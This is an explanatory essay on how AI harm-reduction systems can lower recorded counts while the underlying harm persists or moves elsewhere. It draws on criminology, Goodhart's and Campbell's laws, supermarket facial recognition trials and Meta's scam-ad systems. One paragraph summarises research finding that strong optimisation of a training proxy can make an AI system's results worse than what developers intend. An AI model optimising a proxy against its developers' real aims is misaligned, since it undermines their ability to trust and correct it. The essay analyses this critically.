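# When AI systems reduce the measured symptom and leave the underlying problem

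## How a count can fall while the harm does not

Organisations use AI systems to reduce many kinds of harm, including shop theft, fraudulent payments, abusive posts and complications during surgery. To judge whether a system works, they usually use a number that their staff or software already produce, such as logged incidents, flagged posts or alerts. A number used in this way is a symptom measure. It often falls after the system is introduced, and the organisation reports the fall as a success, but the harm itself may not have fallen. Criminologists, economists and psychologists were studying this problem decades before companies sold AI systems to reduce such harms.

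Suppose a supermarket chain installs software to spot shoplifters, and its staff log 600 thefts in the year before and 400 in the year after. The harm is the thefts themselves, with the lost goods and the threatened staff. Their causes include people who want goods without paying, buyers for stolen goods, and shelves that nobody watches. The harm and its causes together make up the underlying problem. The log is separate from both, because each entry depends on somebody at the chain noticing an incident, deciding to write it down and classifying it. The chain is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system rather than the company that built it, and the log is often the only information it has about the problem.

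Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, separate a model's predictions from the decisions people make with them and from the outcomes that follow. They borrow a diagram from programme evaluation, the "program logic model", which runs from an organisation's resources through its activities to short-term outcomes and final goals. Alerts belong near the activities. One of their examples is the Epic Sepsis Model, hospital software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis, so a high alert count did not mean it was catching most cases.

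### Records, events and the detection rate

An identity connects the log to the harm:

recorded events = actual events × detection rate

The detection rate is the share of actual harmful events that a system or its staff record. If thieves steal from a retail chain 1,000 times in a year and staff record 60% of the thefts, the log contains 600. If staff record only 40% of the same number the next year, it contains 400. The chain can truthfully announce a 33% fall in recorded theft even though the number of thefts has not changed.

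A count can also stay flat or rise while the harm falls. Suppose thefts fall from 1,000 to 800 while better cameras raise the detection rate from 60% to 75%. The log shows 600 thefts in both years, even though thefts fell by a fifth. This matters for AI in particular because many deployers buy these systems to detect more.

The log supplies one number, but the identity has two unknowns, the number of thefts and the detection rate, so the log alone cannot separate them. Someone has to estimate one of them independently, for instance from a stock count. The identity also covers only genuine events, so it does not account for a log that shrinks because the software raises fewer false alarms.

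### Four reasons a count falls

Sometimes a count falls because the harm has fallen. *Displacement*, Hesseling's review of 55 studies for the Dutch justice ministry, reports that robberies at 1,300 London post offices fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985 after the offices put security screens between cashiers and customers. Failed attempts increased because robbers began threatening staff with firearms at the screen, which seldom worked. Staff are unlikely to leave a post office robbery out of the records, so a change in recording probably does not explain the 92% fall.

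A count can fall because the harm has moved elsewhere. On a Dutch housing estate in the same review, reported thefts from cars dropped from 41 to 5 during a crime-prevention project. An evaluator who looked only at the estate would have reported an 88% reduction. But at another location nearby, thefts from cars rose from 47 to 105, so the total for the two places rose from 88 to 110. The project's evaluators attributed this to displacement, which probably explains some of the rise. It cannot explain all of it, because the estate had only 36 fewer thefts while the other location had 58 more. Hesseling warns more generally that changes in the offender population, the opportunities for crime or the overall trend can look like displacement.

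A count also falls when people detect or record fewer cases. The American psychologist Donald Campbell collected examples in a 1970s paper on measuring planned social change (reprinted as Campbell, 2011). Some police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solve. One simple way to do this was to leave citizens' complaints unrecorded until officers had solved them. Outsiders could hardly check this because there was no independent record of the complaints. Campbell also judged that President Nixon's crackdown on crime had mainly corrupted the crime statistics, as police under-recorded offences and downgraded them to less serious categories.

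Finally, the count might have fallen anyway. A shop that installs cameras in December and checks the log in February is comparing the Christmas rush with the quietest weeks of the year. Theft may also have been declining across the country already. Regression to the mean is harder to see. Suppose a chain has 100 shops, each of which logs 20 thefts in an average month, with ordinary random variation. In any one month, the ten worst will log about 28 each by chance. If head office installs its system in those ten, they will log about 20 each the month after, a fall of nearly 29%, even if the system does nothing. This matters in practice because deployers tend to start where the numbers look worst.

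The remedy for all of these is to compare the count with what would have happened without the intervention. This comparison can show that a programme worked as well as that it failed. On a British public housing estate whose ground-floor flats received security devices, burglary did not decline, but it grew much more slowly than on comparison estates. The comparison can also be hard to make. Liu and colleagues note that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell steeply after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment, but they caution that such successes are hard to separate from the wider reform of prosecution happening at the same time.

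### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

Displacement occurs when harm moves to another place, time, target, method or perpetrator, or turns into another offence, instead of stopping. The criminologist Thomas Reppetto identified five forms in 1976, and Robert Barr and Ken Pease added the change of perpetrator in 1990. Hamilton-Smith's *Anticipated Consequences* sets out all six for evaluators of British burglary projects. The table follows those definitions and takes its cases from Hesseling's review, except for the hypothetical drug dealer.

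| What changes | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The same offence against the same type of target, somewhere else | Cameras went into four London Underground stations, and some theft and robbery moved to stations without them |
| Time | The same offence at another time | Detroit imposed a night curfew on juveniles, and the afternoon share of reported crime rose from 13% to 22% |
| Target | The same offence against another type of target | New cars in England had to have steering locks from 1971; their risk of theft fell by a factor of three, and the risk to older cars almost doubled |
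| Method | The same offence by other means | German banks tightened security, and robbers turned to masks, firearms and hostages |
| Offence | A different type of crime | Police in a Dutch city acted against theft from cars, and some offenders seem to have switched to bicycles, shops and pockets |
| Perpetrator | The same offence by a new offender, who replaces one the police removed | Police arrest a drug dealer, and a rival takes over the customers |

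The Detroit figure is a share, so it may have risen only because other crime fell. If afternoon crime had not changed at all, a fall of nearly half in the rest would produce the same 22%. There is also a dispute about whether the last row counts as displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American resource for police and researchers, uses that word only for changes that offenders make to keep offending, and calls the arrival of new offenders replacement. The distinction makes little difference to the people who suffer the harm.

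Of Hesseling's 55 studies, 33 found some displacement and 22 found none. No study found that offenders had replaced all the crime a measure prevented, and in most cases the displacement was quite limited. This is good evidence against the view that crime prevention only moves crime around, but weaker evidence against displacement in a particular case, because evaluators can check only a few places and offences. Pease, quoted in Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, argues that if some burglars turn to robbery, others to cheque fraud and others to drug dealing, "even total displacement would be undetectable", because each small increase would be lost in the normal variation of crime rates.

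In 1994, Clarke and Weisburd proposed the term diffusion of benefits for the reverse effect, a fall in crime that spreads beyond the places, people, offences or times that an intervention covered. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more. Vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet, apparently because children could not tell which buses had cameras. Clarke and Weisburd call it deterrence when offenders overestimate the risk in this way, and discouragement when the effort no longer seems worth the reward. On one British estate, for example, burglars had been breaking into homes for the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The project removed the meters only from homes that had already been burgled, and the risk of burglary fell across the estate, presumably because burglars could no longer count on finding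 a meter.

Diffusion can make an effective system look useless. At the University of Surrey, thefts and vandalism in the car parks fell from 138 in the year before a camera went up to 65 in the year after, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that incidents fell just as much in the one car park the camera did not cover. An evaluator who had used that car park as the comparison would have concluded that the camera had no effect. Even experienced researchers can disagree about whether crime moved to nearby places or fell there too. The evaluation in the table found that crime on the London Underground moved to stations without cameras, while another, which Clarke and Weisburd cite, found that theft and robbery also fell in nearby stations.

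### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Even if a deployer's log has tracked the harm well for years, that gives little assurance that it will still do so once people start using it to guide their decisions.

The best-known statement of the difficulty comes from monetary policy. The British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described the experience of running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so each set a target for the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had targeted. This led him to remark at a conference in Sydney that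 year that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The original correlation may have been real. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns genuine regularities, which depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Suppose that staff in three shops record 60% of thefts, because nobody gains by recording more or fewer. Shops with 1,000, 700 and 200 thefts log 600, 420 and 120, so head office can rank them correctly. It then promises a bonus to any manager whose shop logs 300 thefts or fewer. Staff in the two busier shops stop recording small thefts once they reach 300, while the third shop changes nothing. The shops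 now log 300, 300 and 120. The number of thefts has not changed at any of them, but head office can no longer tell which shop has the most.

A count can fall by more than the harm even when nobody games it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways in which over-optimising a metric becomes useless or harmful, and some need no dishonesty. Suppose opportunists commit 700 of a shop's 1,000 thefts and staff record 75% of these, while organised thieves commit the other 300 and staff record only 25%. The log shows 600 thefts (525 plus 75). Visible cameras then prevent 400 of the opportunists' thefts and none of the organised ones. Recorded thefts halve to 300, but actual thefts fall by only 40%. Staff now record 50% of thefts rather than 60%, though they are no less diligent. If organised thieves take more expensive goods, the value stolen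 falls by less than 40%.

Campbell's law overlaps with Goodhart's but adds that relying on an indicator can damage the work it measures as well as the indicator itself. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". When police were judged by clearance rates, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. When an employment office rated its staff by the number of people they placed, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

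The pressure also comes from the people who set the targets. Goodhart points out that authorities want to show that they have met their own targets, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as experiments*, had already observed that most administrators prefer evaluations whose outcomes they can control. A deployer that has bought an AI system and announced the purchase is in much the same position.

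Goodhart's and Campbell's laws are informal generalizations rather than laws like those of physics. Goodhart called his a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, and Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. The laws are a reason to check whether a measure still works under pressure, but they can't be used to estimate how badly it will fail.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) examine when optimising a proxy stops helping in the training of general-purpose AI. Developers cannot write down exactly what they want, so the formal objective differs from their intent, and limits on data, model size and computing power keep the trained model from fully satisfying even that objective. Drawing on recent mathematical results, they argue that under strong optimisation such gaps can make the proxy and the developer's real utility negatively correlated.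 Further gains on the proxy then make matters worse, and nobody can locate the turning point beforehand.

As a toy calculation, let *x* be the pressure a chain puts on its managers to reduce log entries. Suppose each unit of pressure removes 50 entries, while the number of thefts prevented is 50*x* − 5*x*², because managers increasingly move staff from the shop floor to disputing and reclassifying incidents. Prevention peaks at 125 thefts when *x* is 5. At *x* = 10, the log is 500 entries shorter, but the chain has prevented no thefts. Someone who watched only the log would see steady progress throughout, and early data would show count and harm falling together. Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful regime is plausibly the default for the systems they discuss, but they do not prove it for any particular one. Applying their argument to a shop's incident log is an analogy.

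### When relieving a symptom is worth it

Treating a symptom can still be well worth doing, even if it leaves the causes alone. When gas suppliers in England and Wales gradually removed carbon monoxide from domestic gas, suicides declined, and researchers found no substantial shift to other methods. The change saved lives without addressing people's reasons for wanting to die. The same result can't be assumed elsewhere, since Hesseling reports a smaller effect on overall suicide rates in Scotland and the Netherlands, and cites one review of restrictions on lethal means that did find some switching.

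Displacing harm can also be an improvement. Barr and Pease called displacement benign when it replaces serious crimes with lesser ones or moves them away from the most vulnerable people. In the English town of Burnley, criminal damage rose during a burglary prevention project. Hamilton-Smith suggests that part of the rise came from burglars who tried and failed to break into better-secured homes, which would have left residents with a smaller loss than a burglary.

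It therefore matters what the deployer claimed and who bears the remaining harm. A chain that reports fewer recorded thefts in its own shops is making a claim only about its records. To claim that it has reduced theft, it needs evidence about the share of thefts it detects and about theft in nearby shops. The steering locks protected new cars, but Hesseling cites the researchers' conclusion that displacement to older cars offset the gain. The owners of those older cars, who had no say, ended up with nearly twice the risk.

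## Facial recognition against shoplifting and violence in supermarkets

Supermarkets in New Zealand and Britain have begun using facial recognition to spot people who have stolen from them or threatened their staff. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand co-operative with more than 300 stores, tested the technology in 2024 and hired an outside firm to evaluate it. Sainsbury's, Britain's second-largest supermarket chain, has released a few headline figures from its own stores. The Foodstuffs evidence is much stronger. Serious incidents probably fell in the stores using facial recognition, but the figures Foodstuffs has released do not show whether the people who stopped coming stole or made threats elsewhere.

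### How a store system works

The system depends on a watchlist of people who have caused trouble in the store before. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets out who can go on it. Staff may add someone who has assaulted or threatened people, damaged property, stolen high-value goods, or returned despite a trespass notice, a formal ban from the premises. They may also add accomplices, such as getaway drivers. They take the picture from the store's security cameras, and two trained employees must agree that the person meets the criteria. Nobody under 18 can go on the list. Offenders stay on it for up to two years and accomplices for three months.

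When a customer walks in, software from the Australian company Vix Vizion computes a biometric template, a digital signature of the face, and compares it with the templates on the watchlist. The software alerts staff if the closest match scores 93% or more, and otherwise deletes the customer's image and template within 60 seconds. The score measures how alike two templates are, not the probability that the software has the right person. Foodstuffs set the threshold at 90% during the trial and raised it afterwards on the advice of the evaluator and the Privacy Commissioner. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist.

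Two employees then compare the faces. If both confirm the match, they decide how to respond; otherwise, nothing further happens. Foodstuffs North Island reported that, in early results, staff asked the person to leave in just under half of cases, watched them in about a quarter, and took no action in another quarter.

The technology can therefore reduce harm by letting staff step in early or by keeping away people who expect to be recognised. It does nothing about someone who has never caused trouble in that store. According to the 2026 assessment, repeat offenders committed 58% of the recorded retail crime at the stores with facial recognition between 2023 and 2025, so even a perfect system would have missed a large share of it.

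That percentage also depends on recognition, because a store can count someone as a repeat offender only if it knows the person has offended before. Foodstuffs put repeat offenders' share at about 25% across all its stores in the year to August 2023, and at 47% for 2023 to 2025. Some of the increase may reflect better identification.

### Where a barred person can still go

Each Foodstuffs North Island store keeps its own watchlist and doesn't share it with other stores. *Facial Recognition*, the company's public page on the technology, lists 24 stores that use it, including two each in Napier, Hamilton, Whangārei and Palmerston North. Someone on one Napier store's watchlist won't set off an alert at the other unless staff there have also added them after an incident in that store. Keeping the lists separate protects privacy and limits the harm when staff add the wrong person, but a thief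 who gives up on one store can still go to another supermarket, often in the same town.

Facewatch, which supplies Sainsbury's, shares watchlist entries between its subscribers in an area, so a person enrolled by one shop can set off an alert at a nearby competitor. This should make it harder for thieves to move between subscribing shops, and make shops that do not subscribe or are outside the area relatively more attractive to them. It also means that a mistaken entry can set off alerts for an innocent shopper at several shops. But a shared list could help to measure displacement. If someone barred from one shop keeps triggering alerts at others, Facewatch's records would show that the person is still visiting shops, which separate lists could not show.

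Foodstuffs South Island, a separate co-operative, began a trial at three stores in October 2025. Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores* describes how the co-operative hosts and manages the system centrally. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that the co-operative had identified 206 repeat offenders at 38 stores in 32 suburbs, involved in more than a thousand events in a year, or about five each. The number who offended at more than one store would be more useful here, because people who already move between shops can easily replace one with another.

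### The 2024 trial

Foodstuffs North Island had used facial recognition since at least 2018, according to *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial*, an article by Consumer NZ, New Zealand's main consumer organisation. Deputy Privacy Commissioner Liz MacPherson said the company did not appear to have recorded whether the technology kept people safe, and that her office would not want a national rollout without a trial. Foodstuffs hired Scarlatti, an analytics firm, to design and evaluate one.

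Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Trial* (2024) describes a plan to compare up to 25 stores using the system with at least 25 similar stores that would keep their existing methods. The trial ran in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports that the cameras scanned faces almost 226 million times, counting repeat visits, and that the software raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208 as matches. That is about one alert for every 130,000 scans, or one every three days in an average store.

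Scarlatti estimated that the system had reduced serious harmful behaviour in the trial stores by 16%. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) equates this with about 100 averted events, including assaults, abuse and disorderly conduct. The company's later assessment puts the number at about 115. Scarlatti's director, Adam Barker, attributed around half of the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders before they could do more harm, and the rest to offenders who stopped returning.

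Both halves of Barker's split could involve displacement, because someone whom staff turn away at the door can go to another shop just as easily as someone who never came. The split explains how the trial stores got rid of the trouble, but it doesn't show where the trouble went.

The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, ran an inquiry alongside the trial and accepted that facial recognition had made a clear difference in the stores, especially to the most serious incidents. interest.co.nz's *Facial recognition technology trial reduced violence in supermarkets* gives the figures from the inquiry report. Physical violence occurred in 12 of 85 incidents in the first half of the trial and 1 of 48 in the second. The numbers are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If the 13 violent incidents were scattered at random among all 133, there would be about a one in fifty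 chance of the later group containing at most one. However, comparing the two halves cannot separate the effect of the system from the effect of anything else that changed between autumn and spring.

This matters because serious incidents were falling elsewhere too. When Foodstuffs North Island announced its early results, it reported that serious incidents had dropped by 42% in one quarter across all its stores, more than nine in ten of which were not in the trial. Its chief executive, Chris Quin, wondered whether the "well-publicised" trial had made a difference. That would be a diffusion of benefits, as on the English buses, where a few cameras seemed to protect the whole fleet. It is possible, since few offenders would know which stores had the system. But a general dip in serious incidents would produce the same figures, and total incidents rose by nearly 5% in the next quarter.

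A reliable control group would have done much to settle this, but the trial's became unreliable. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, Mary Sagen uses the full inquiry report to describe how the stores without facial recognition lost enthusiasm and reported less regularly. The evaluators therefore resorted to a non-random comparison of how outcomes changed over time. Sagen concludes that the trial failed to show that the technology was necessary. That may be right as a legal argument about whether a less intrusive measure would have worked, but it goes too far as a judgement on whether harm fell, because a weaker comparison makes the 16% reduction less certain but doesn't show that there was none. Scarlatti called its evidence strong, and the Commissioner's office visited stores and weighed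 its own observations before accepting the result.

Neither the company's account of Scarlatti's report nor the Commissioner's summary includes an estimate of displacement. The planned design would not have produced one, because the control stores were selected for their similarity to the trial stores. To look for displacement, an evaluator would need counts from the shops nearest the trial stores, including competitors' shops. If any control stores were nearby and offenders moved to them from trial stores, the comparison would also have exaggerated the benefit.

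### Consumer NZ's objection

According to the early results, the system avoided 130 incidents such as assault and verbal abuse. Consumer NZ pointed out that Foodstuffs had reported exactly 130 incidents of assault or abuse across all 320 of its stores between October 2023 and March 2024. It seemed implausible that 25 stores could avoid in six months as many incidents as 320 stores had recorded. Consumer NZ asked for the crime figures and for the number of incidents that the company had expected in the trial stores. Foodstuffs refused to provide the figures and did not say how many incidents it had expected. Without addressing the discrepancy, the company replied publicly that facial recognition was "not a complete answer", but that every incident it helped prevent made a huge difference to people's lives.

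The final estimate was slightly lower, but it is still hard to reconcile with the company's own reports. If the 115 avoided events were 16% of what would otherwise have happened, Scarlatti must have expected about 720 serious events in the 25 stores. This is more than five times the number of assaults and abuse incidents that the whole company had reported over a similar period. The most likely explanation is that Scarlatti counted a wider range of behaviour, since its definition included disorderly conduct. Foodstuffs uses a still wider category, "harmful events", in its 2026 assessment and counts more than 7,000 of them a year. The trial stores may also have had more crime than average, or recorded it more thoroughly. The discrepancy therefore does not refute the estimate, but readers can learn little from a number of avoided incidents unless the company also publishes the number it expected.

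### Mistaken identity

Staff approached the wrong person nine times during the trial and asked two of these people to leave. Foodstuffs compared its errors with all 1,742 alerts. It is fairer to compare them with only the alerts where staff approached someone, about half of the total, because nobody checked the identity of the rest in the same way. Consumer NZ had made the same argument about an earlier count of five errors. This comparison gives an error rate of about one in 97. The true rate may be higher. Sagen counts 117 possible failures of the checking process, but in most of these cases the store's notes were unclear, so they may not be errors.

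One of the people misidentified was a Māori woman in Rotorua, whom staff banned even though she showed them identification. The NZ Herald reports that she now shops at a Pak'nSave, another Foodstuffs brand, that does not have facial recognition. Scarlatti found no detectable change in sales at the trial stores compared with other Foodstuffs stores, which suggests that few other customers left. A shoplifter can avoid facial recognition just as easily by switching to a store that does not have it.

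### The 2026 update and the rise across all stores

The trial stores kept the system after September 2024, and Scarlatti kept collecting data. Foodstuffs North Island reported in August 2026 that the system had reduced serious harmful behaviour by an estimated 13%, shoplifting by 23% and breaches of trespass notices by 31% between the start of the trial and early July 2026. Scarlatti estimated that about 369 serious incidents had been avoided.

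These estimates make it less likely that the trial's result was a short-lived novelty, though they suggest that the effect has weakened slightly. Subtracting the 115 events from the trial leaves about 254 over the following 22 months, or 12 a month, compared with 16 a month during the trial. By the same calculation, the later reduction is about 12%, compared with the original 16%. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it could also be the start of a decline. Sagen expected one because studies have found that the deterrent effect of security cameras fades with time.

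The recorded fall in trespass breaches may understate the actual fall. During the trial, Foodstuffs North Island found that stores with facial recognition became about 40% better than control stores at recognising people they had banned, which alone would raise the number of breaches recorded. Suppose a store had 100 breaches and staff noticed 50. With 40% better recognition, they would have noticed 70. A 31% fall in recorded breaches, from 50 to 34 or 35, would then mean that about 49 breaches actually occurred, roughly half the original number. This calculation fails if Scarlatti had already adjusted for better recognition, but in either case better recognition would not explain the recorded fall.

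Shoplifting is harder to judge, because staff miss much of it and facial recognition helps them notice only the thieves they already know. A stock count would provide an independent check on shoplifting. The 2026 assessment mentions reduced stock loss as a benefit to the stores but gives no figure.

The same document reports that Foodstuffs recorded 7,257 harmful events across all its stores in 2025, up 5.9% on 2024. Including thefts, the total was 18,217, up 3.4%. These increases, alongside the falls in the stores with facial recognition, could mean that offenders moved to the other stores, or that crime was rising anyway and the system held it back.

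One reason is that the estimated effect is small. The estimated 369 avoided incidents over 29 months come to about 150 a year, only 2% of the harmful events the company recorded in 2025. Another reason is that the total for all stores hardly changes when an offender moves from one Foodstuffs store to another. Suppose, for simplicity, that the stores had switched the system on at the start of 2025. If harmful events would otherwise have risen by 8% and the system prevented 2% outright, the company would have recorded a rise of about 6%. It would have recorded the same rise if the underlying trend had been 6% and every deterred offender had gone to another Foodstuffs store. If they had gone to a competitor instead, the company's total would have been 2% below the trend, which would have looked like prevention.

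The stores switched the system on in February 2024, so it ran for nearly all of 2024 and 2025. Any displacement that began with the trial would already have raised the 2024 figure, so it would not appear in the rise from 2024 to 2025. The two sets of figures also measure different things. Harmful events include burglary, robbery and breaches of trespass notices, while Scarlatti estimated serious behaviour and trespass breaches separately.

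Counts from neighbouring shops would be more informative, and they could soon become available in one suburb. Foodstuffs' Papakura supermarket, in the Auckland suburb of Takanini, uses facial recognition. In December 2026, News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026) reported that Woolworths, New Zealand's other large supermarket group, was testing the technology at two stores, one of them also in Takanini. Woolworths said it was responding to a 360% rise over four years in incidents involving weapons at its stores nationwide. That period began more than a year before the Foodstuffs trial, so the increase is poor evidence that offenders moved from one chain to the other. Comparing the incident log of the Takanini Woolworths with those of Woolworths stores far from any Foodstuffs camera would be a much better test.

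### Sainsbury's and the people who did not return

Sainsbury's first tried Facewatch at two stores, in Sydenham and at Oldfield Park in Bath. By July 2026 it had the system in 55 stores and planned to add as many as 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). The company has reported a 46% fall in logged incidents and has said that 90% of the people the system identified did not return to its stores. SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026) repeats the 90% figure.

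The two numbers are consistent if the people identified had been responsible for about 51% of incidents, since losing 90% of them would then cut logged incidents by 46%. That share is plausible, as Foodstuffs attributes 58% of recorded crime at its facial recognition stores to repeat offenders. There is no particular reason to doubt that incidents fell at the Sainsbury's stores. But the 46% is a change in logged incidents, so it is not comparable to Scarlatti's 16%, which is an estimate of the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the system.

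The 90% figure is even weaker evidence about theft in general. Suppose 100 people each steal from a store once a month, and only ten trigger another alert after the store enrols them in its facial recognition system. The table gives four possible explanations for why the other 90 don't.

| What the 90 people do | Share the store reports as not returning | Monthly thefts at the store | Monthly thefts elsewhere | Change in all thefts |
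|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop stealing | 90% | 10 | 0 | 90 fewer |
| Steal as often from other shops | 90% | 10 | 90 | None |
| Half stop and half go to other shops | 90% | 10 | 45 | 45 fewer |
| Come back with their faces covered | 90% | 100 | 0 | None |

The store would report the same result in all four cases. Its own stock counts could expose only the last one, and nothing inside the store could distinguish the first three. With both deterrence and displacement, the store would see only that someone didn't come.

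Some people would also have stayed away without the cameras, for example because they were only passing through, had moved house or had gone to prison. To know how much of the 90% the system caused, Sainsbury's would need to follow similar offenders at stores without it. If 70% of those did not return either, the system would account for only 20 of the 90 percentage points.

As Sainsbury's extends the system to 200 stores, people who want to avoid it will have fewer branches to go to. Facewatch's shared lists may also rule out some competitors. The remaining shops will include small independent ones that cannot afford the service, and their losses will not appear in Sainsbury's published figures. The expansion also exposes more innocent customers to mistakes. Staff have already wrongly ejected at least one shopper after an alert, for which the company apologised and promised further training.

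### Why the same people keep stealing

Whether a barred person steals elsewhere probably depends a good deal on why they steal. Someone who steals to pay for drugs will still need money after a shop bans them. A group that steals goods to order can drive to the next town. A person who steals on impulse from a shop they pass every day may stop when it becomes awkward to go in. Facial recognition could therefore reduce impulsive theft overall but mostly move the other two kinds elsewhere. Scarlatti's published results are broken down by type of offence, not motive, so they do not show how many people of each kind the stores deterred.

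Foodstuffs North Island also describes conditions that let people keep offending. It reports that the police, who are short of resources, have told its stores that they do not attend thefts worth less than $1,000. For these thefts, a store can ban the offender and send the police a claim with its own evidence, but it can do little else right away. Facial recognition partly makes up for this by helping staff enforce bans. It also helps them find the footage they need for a prosecution, which might stop an offender for longer than a ban from one shop. Foodstuffs has not reported how many prosecutions followed from alerts.

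Stores in poorer areas told the company that they felt increasingly helpless and that offenders were becoming more brazen. Sagen blames job losses, the cost of living and the after-effects of the pandemic, and criticises the Commissioner's inquiry for barely mentioning them. This criticism of the inquiry's scope is reasonable, but Sagen offers no evidence of how much each factor contributes to theft. Hardship across a population also does not by itself explain why a small number of people commit so much of the recorded crime.

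Woolworths' head of safety, Denva Wren, suggested in News Wire that some people who pull out knives and machetes in the chain's stores may be carrying them for self-defence. If so, keeping those people out of one supermarket would protect its staff but leave the weapons on the street.

The Foodstuffs trial cannot show whether money spent on the causes of shoplifting and violence would have achieved more. It compared facial recognition with stores' existing methods, such as guards who relied on memory, but not with a larger security team, a police unit assigned to prolific shoplifters, or treatment for offenders with an addiction. According to Sagen, the inquiry report records that most people in one survey preferred, in principle, more security staff to facial recognition. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, Warner describes the Commissioner's findings as "not a green light" for the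 rest of the retail sector.

### Protecting staff as an aim in itself

Retailers can answer that they never undertook to reduce crime across the country. Foodstuffs bases its case on its stores' "legal and moral obligation to provide a safe workplace", and says the system is meant to prevent repeated harm by previous offenders. Its general counsel, Julian Benefield, has said that assaults can be life-changing for the employees who suffer them. An employer can ordinarily lock a door without having to show that this makes the whole neighbourhood safer. If a warning lets a checkout worker call for help before a violent customer reaches the till, the worker is better off, even if that customer goes on to offend elsewhere.

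Violence may also move less readily than theft. Foodstuffs describes theft as a leading indicator of other harmful behaviour, and its stores report increasing violence associated with theft. Some of that violence presumably begins when staff confront a thief. A barred offender who goes to a shop where nobody intervenes may steal just as much and hurt nobody. Facial recognition would then have displaced the theft but prevented the assault, which is a clear improvement and close to what Barr and Pease meant by benign displacement. But the violence could also move with the offender. Staff at the next shop may confront the same person without knowing about the earlier violence, because the first shop's watchlist is confidential.

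The argument from staff safety is strongest for an individual store, which employs its own people and can judge the system by what happens to them. The argument is weaker when the co-operative makes it for more than 300 stores, because workers at stores without cameras have the same claim to protection as workers at stores with them. According to the NZ Herald, Foodstuffs has already drawn a distinction between store and co-operative in the Rotorua woman's case, arguing before the tribunal that she had complained against the wrong party because the store belonged to its owner-operators.

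## Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

When Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, blocks a fraudulent advertisement in one country, its own software may show the advertisement more often in other countries without the advertiser doing anything. Reuters reported this in 2025, based on internal Meta documents, in articles reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, objected that the documents "present a selective view" of the company's work against fraud.

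Displacement is easier to trace here than in supermarkets, because Meta can follow the same advertiser from country to country. There is little doubt that Taiwan reduced scam ads at home and that some of them moved abroad. It is harder to judge whether fraud fell worldwide. Meta's published figures are consistent with a large fall, but they could look much the same if fraudsters had only become harder to detect.

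### How Meta bans, charges and delivers

A typical scam ad shows a faked video in which a well-known person appears to claim they made money from an investment. The ad leads to a web page that asks for payment details, or to a WhatsApp group where a fake adviser continues the scam. The underlying problem is the money people lose and the criminal businesses that take it. Two of Meta's automated systems affect how many people reach the web page.

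Meta uses a classifier, software that estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents Reuters reviewed, Meta bans an advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. Suppose the classifier gives 1,000 advertisers a probability of 80% each, and its estimates are accurate. About 800 of them are fraudsters, but Meta bans none of the 1,000. The high threshold means few honest businesses lose their accounts, since no more than about one in 20 of the advertisers Meta bans should be innocent.

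Meta charges likely fraudsters below the threshold more for ads. Advertisers bid for space in an auction, and Meta counts these suspects' bids at less than their full value, a practice its staff called "penalty bids". In a hypothetical auction, an honest shop bids $10 to show its ad to a thousand people and a suspect bids $12. If Meta counts only three-quarters of the suspect's bid, the $12 counts as $9 and the shop wins. The suspect would have to bid more than $13.33 to win. Meta therefore sells fewer scam ads but earns more from each one it sells. Stone said the purpose was to reduce scam ads, and that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

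The penalty probably drives out the least profitable scams first. A fraudster who expects to take $50 from every thousand viewers can afford the higher price, so the number of scam ads may fall by a larger percentage than the amount of money people lose to them.

The other system delivers the ads and chooses who sees each one based on their interests. Meta's staff noted that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them. The system is meant to work this way for legitimate products such as running shoes, but it also concentrates scams on the people most likely to fall for them. It delivers ads across all the countries an advertiser has selected, which became important in Taiwan.

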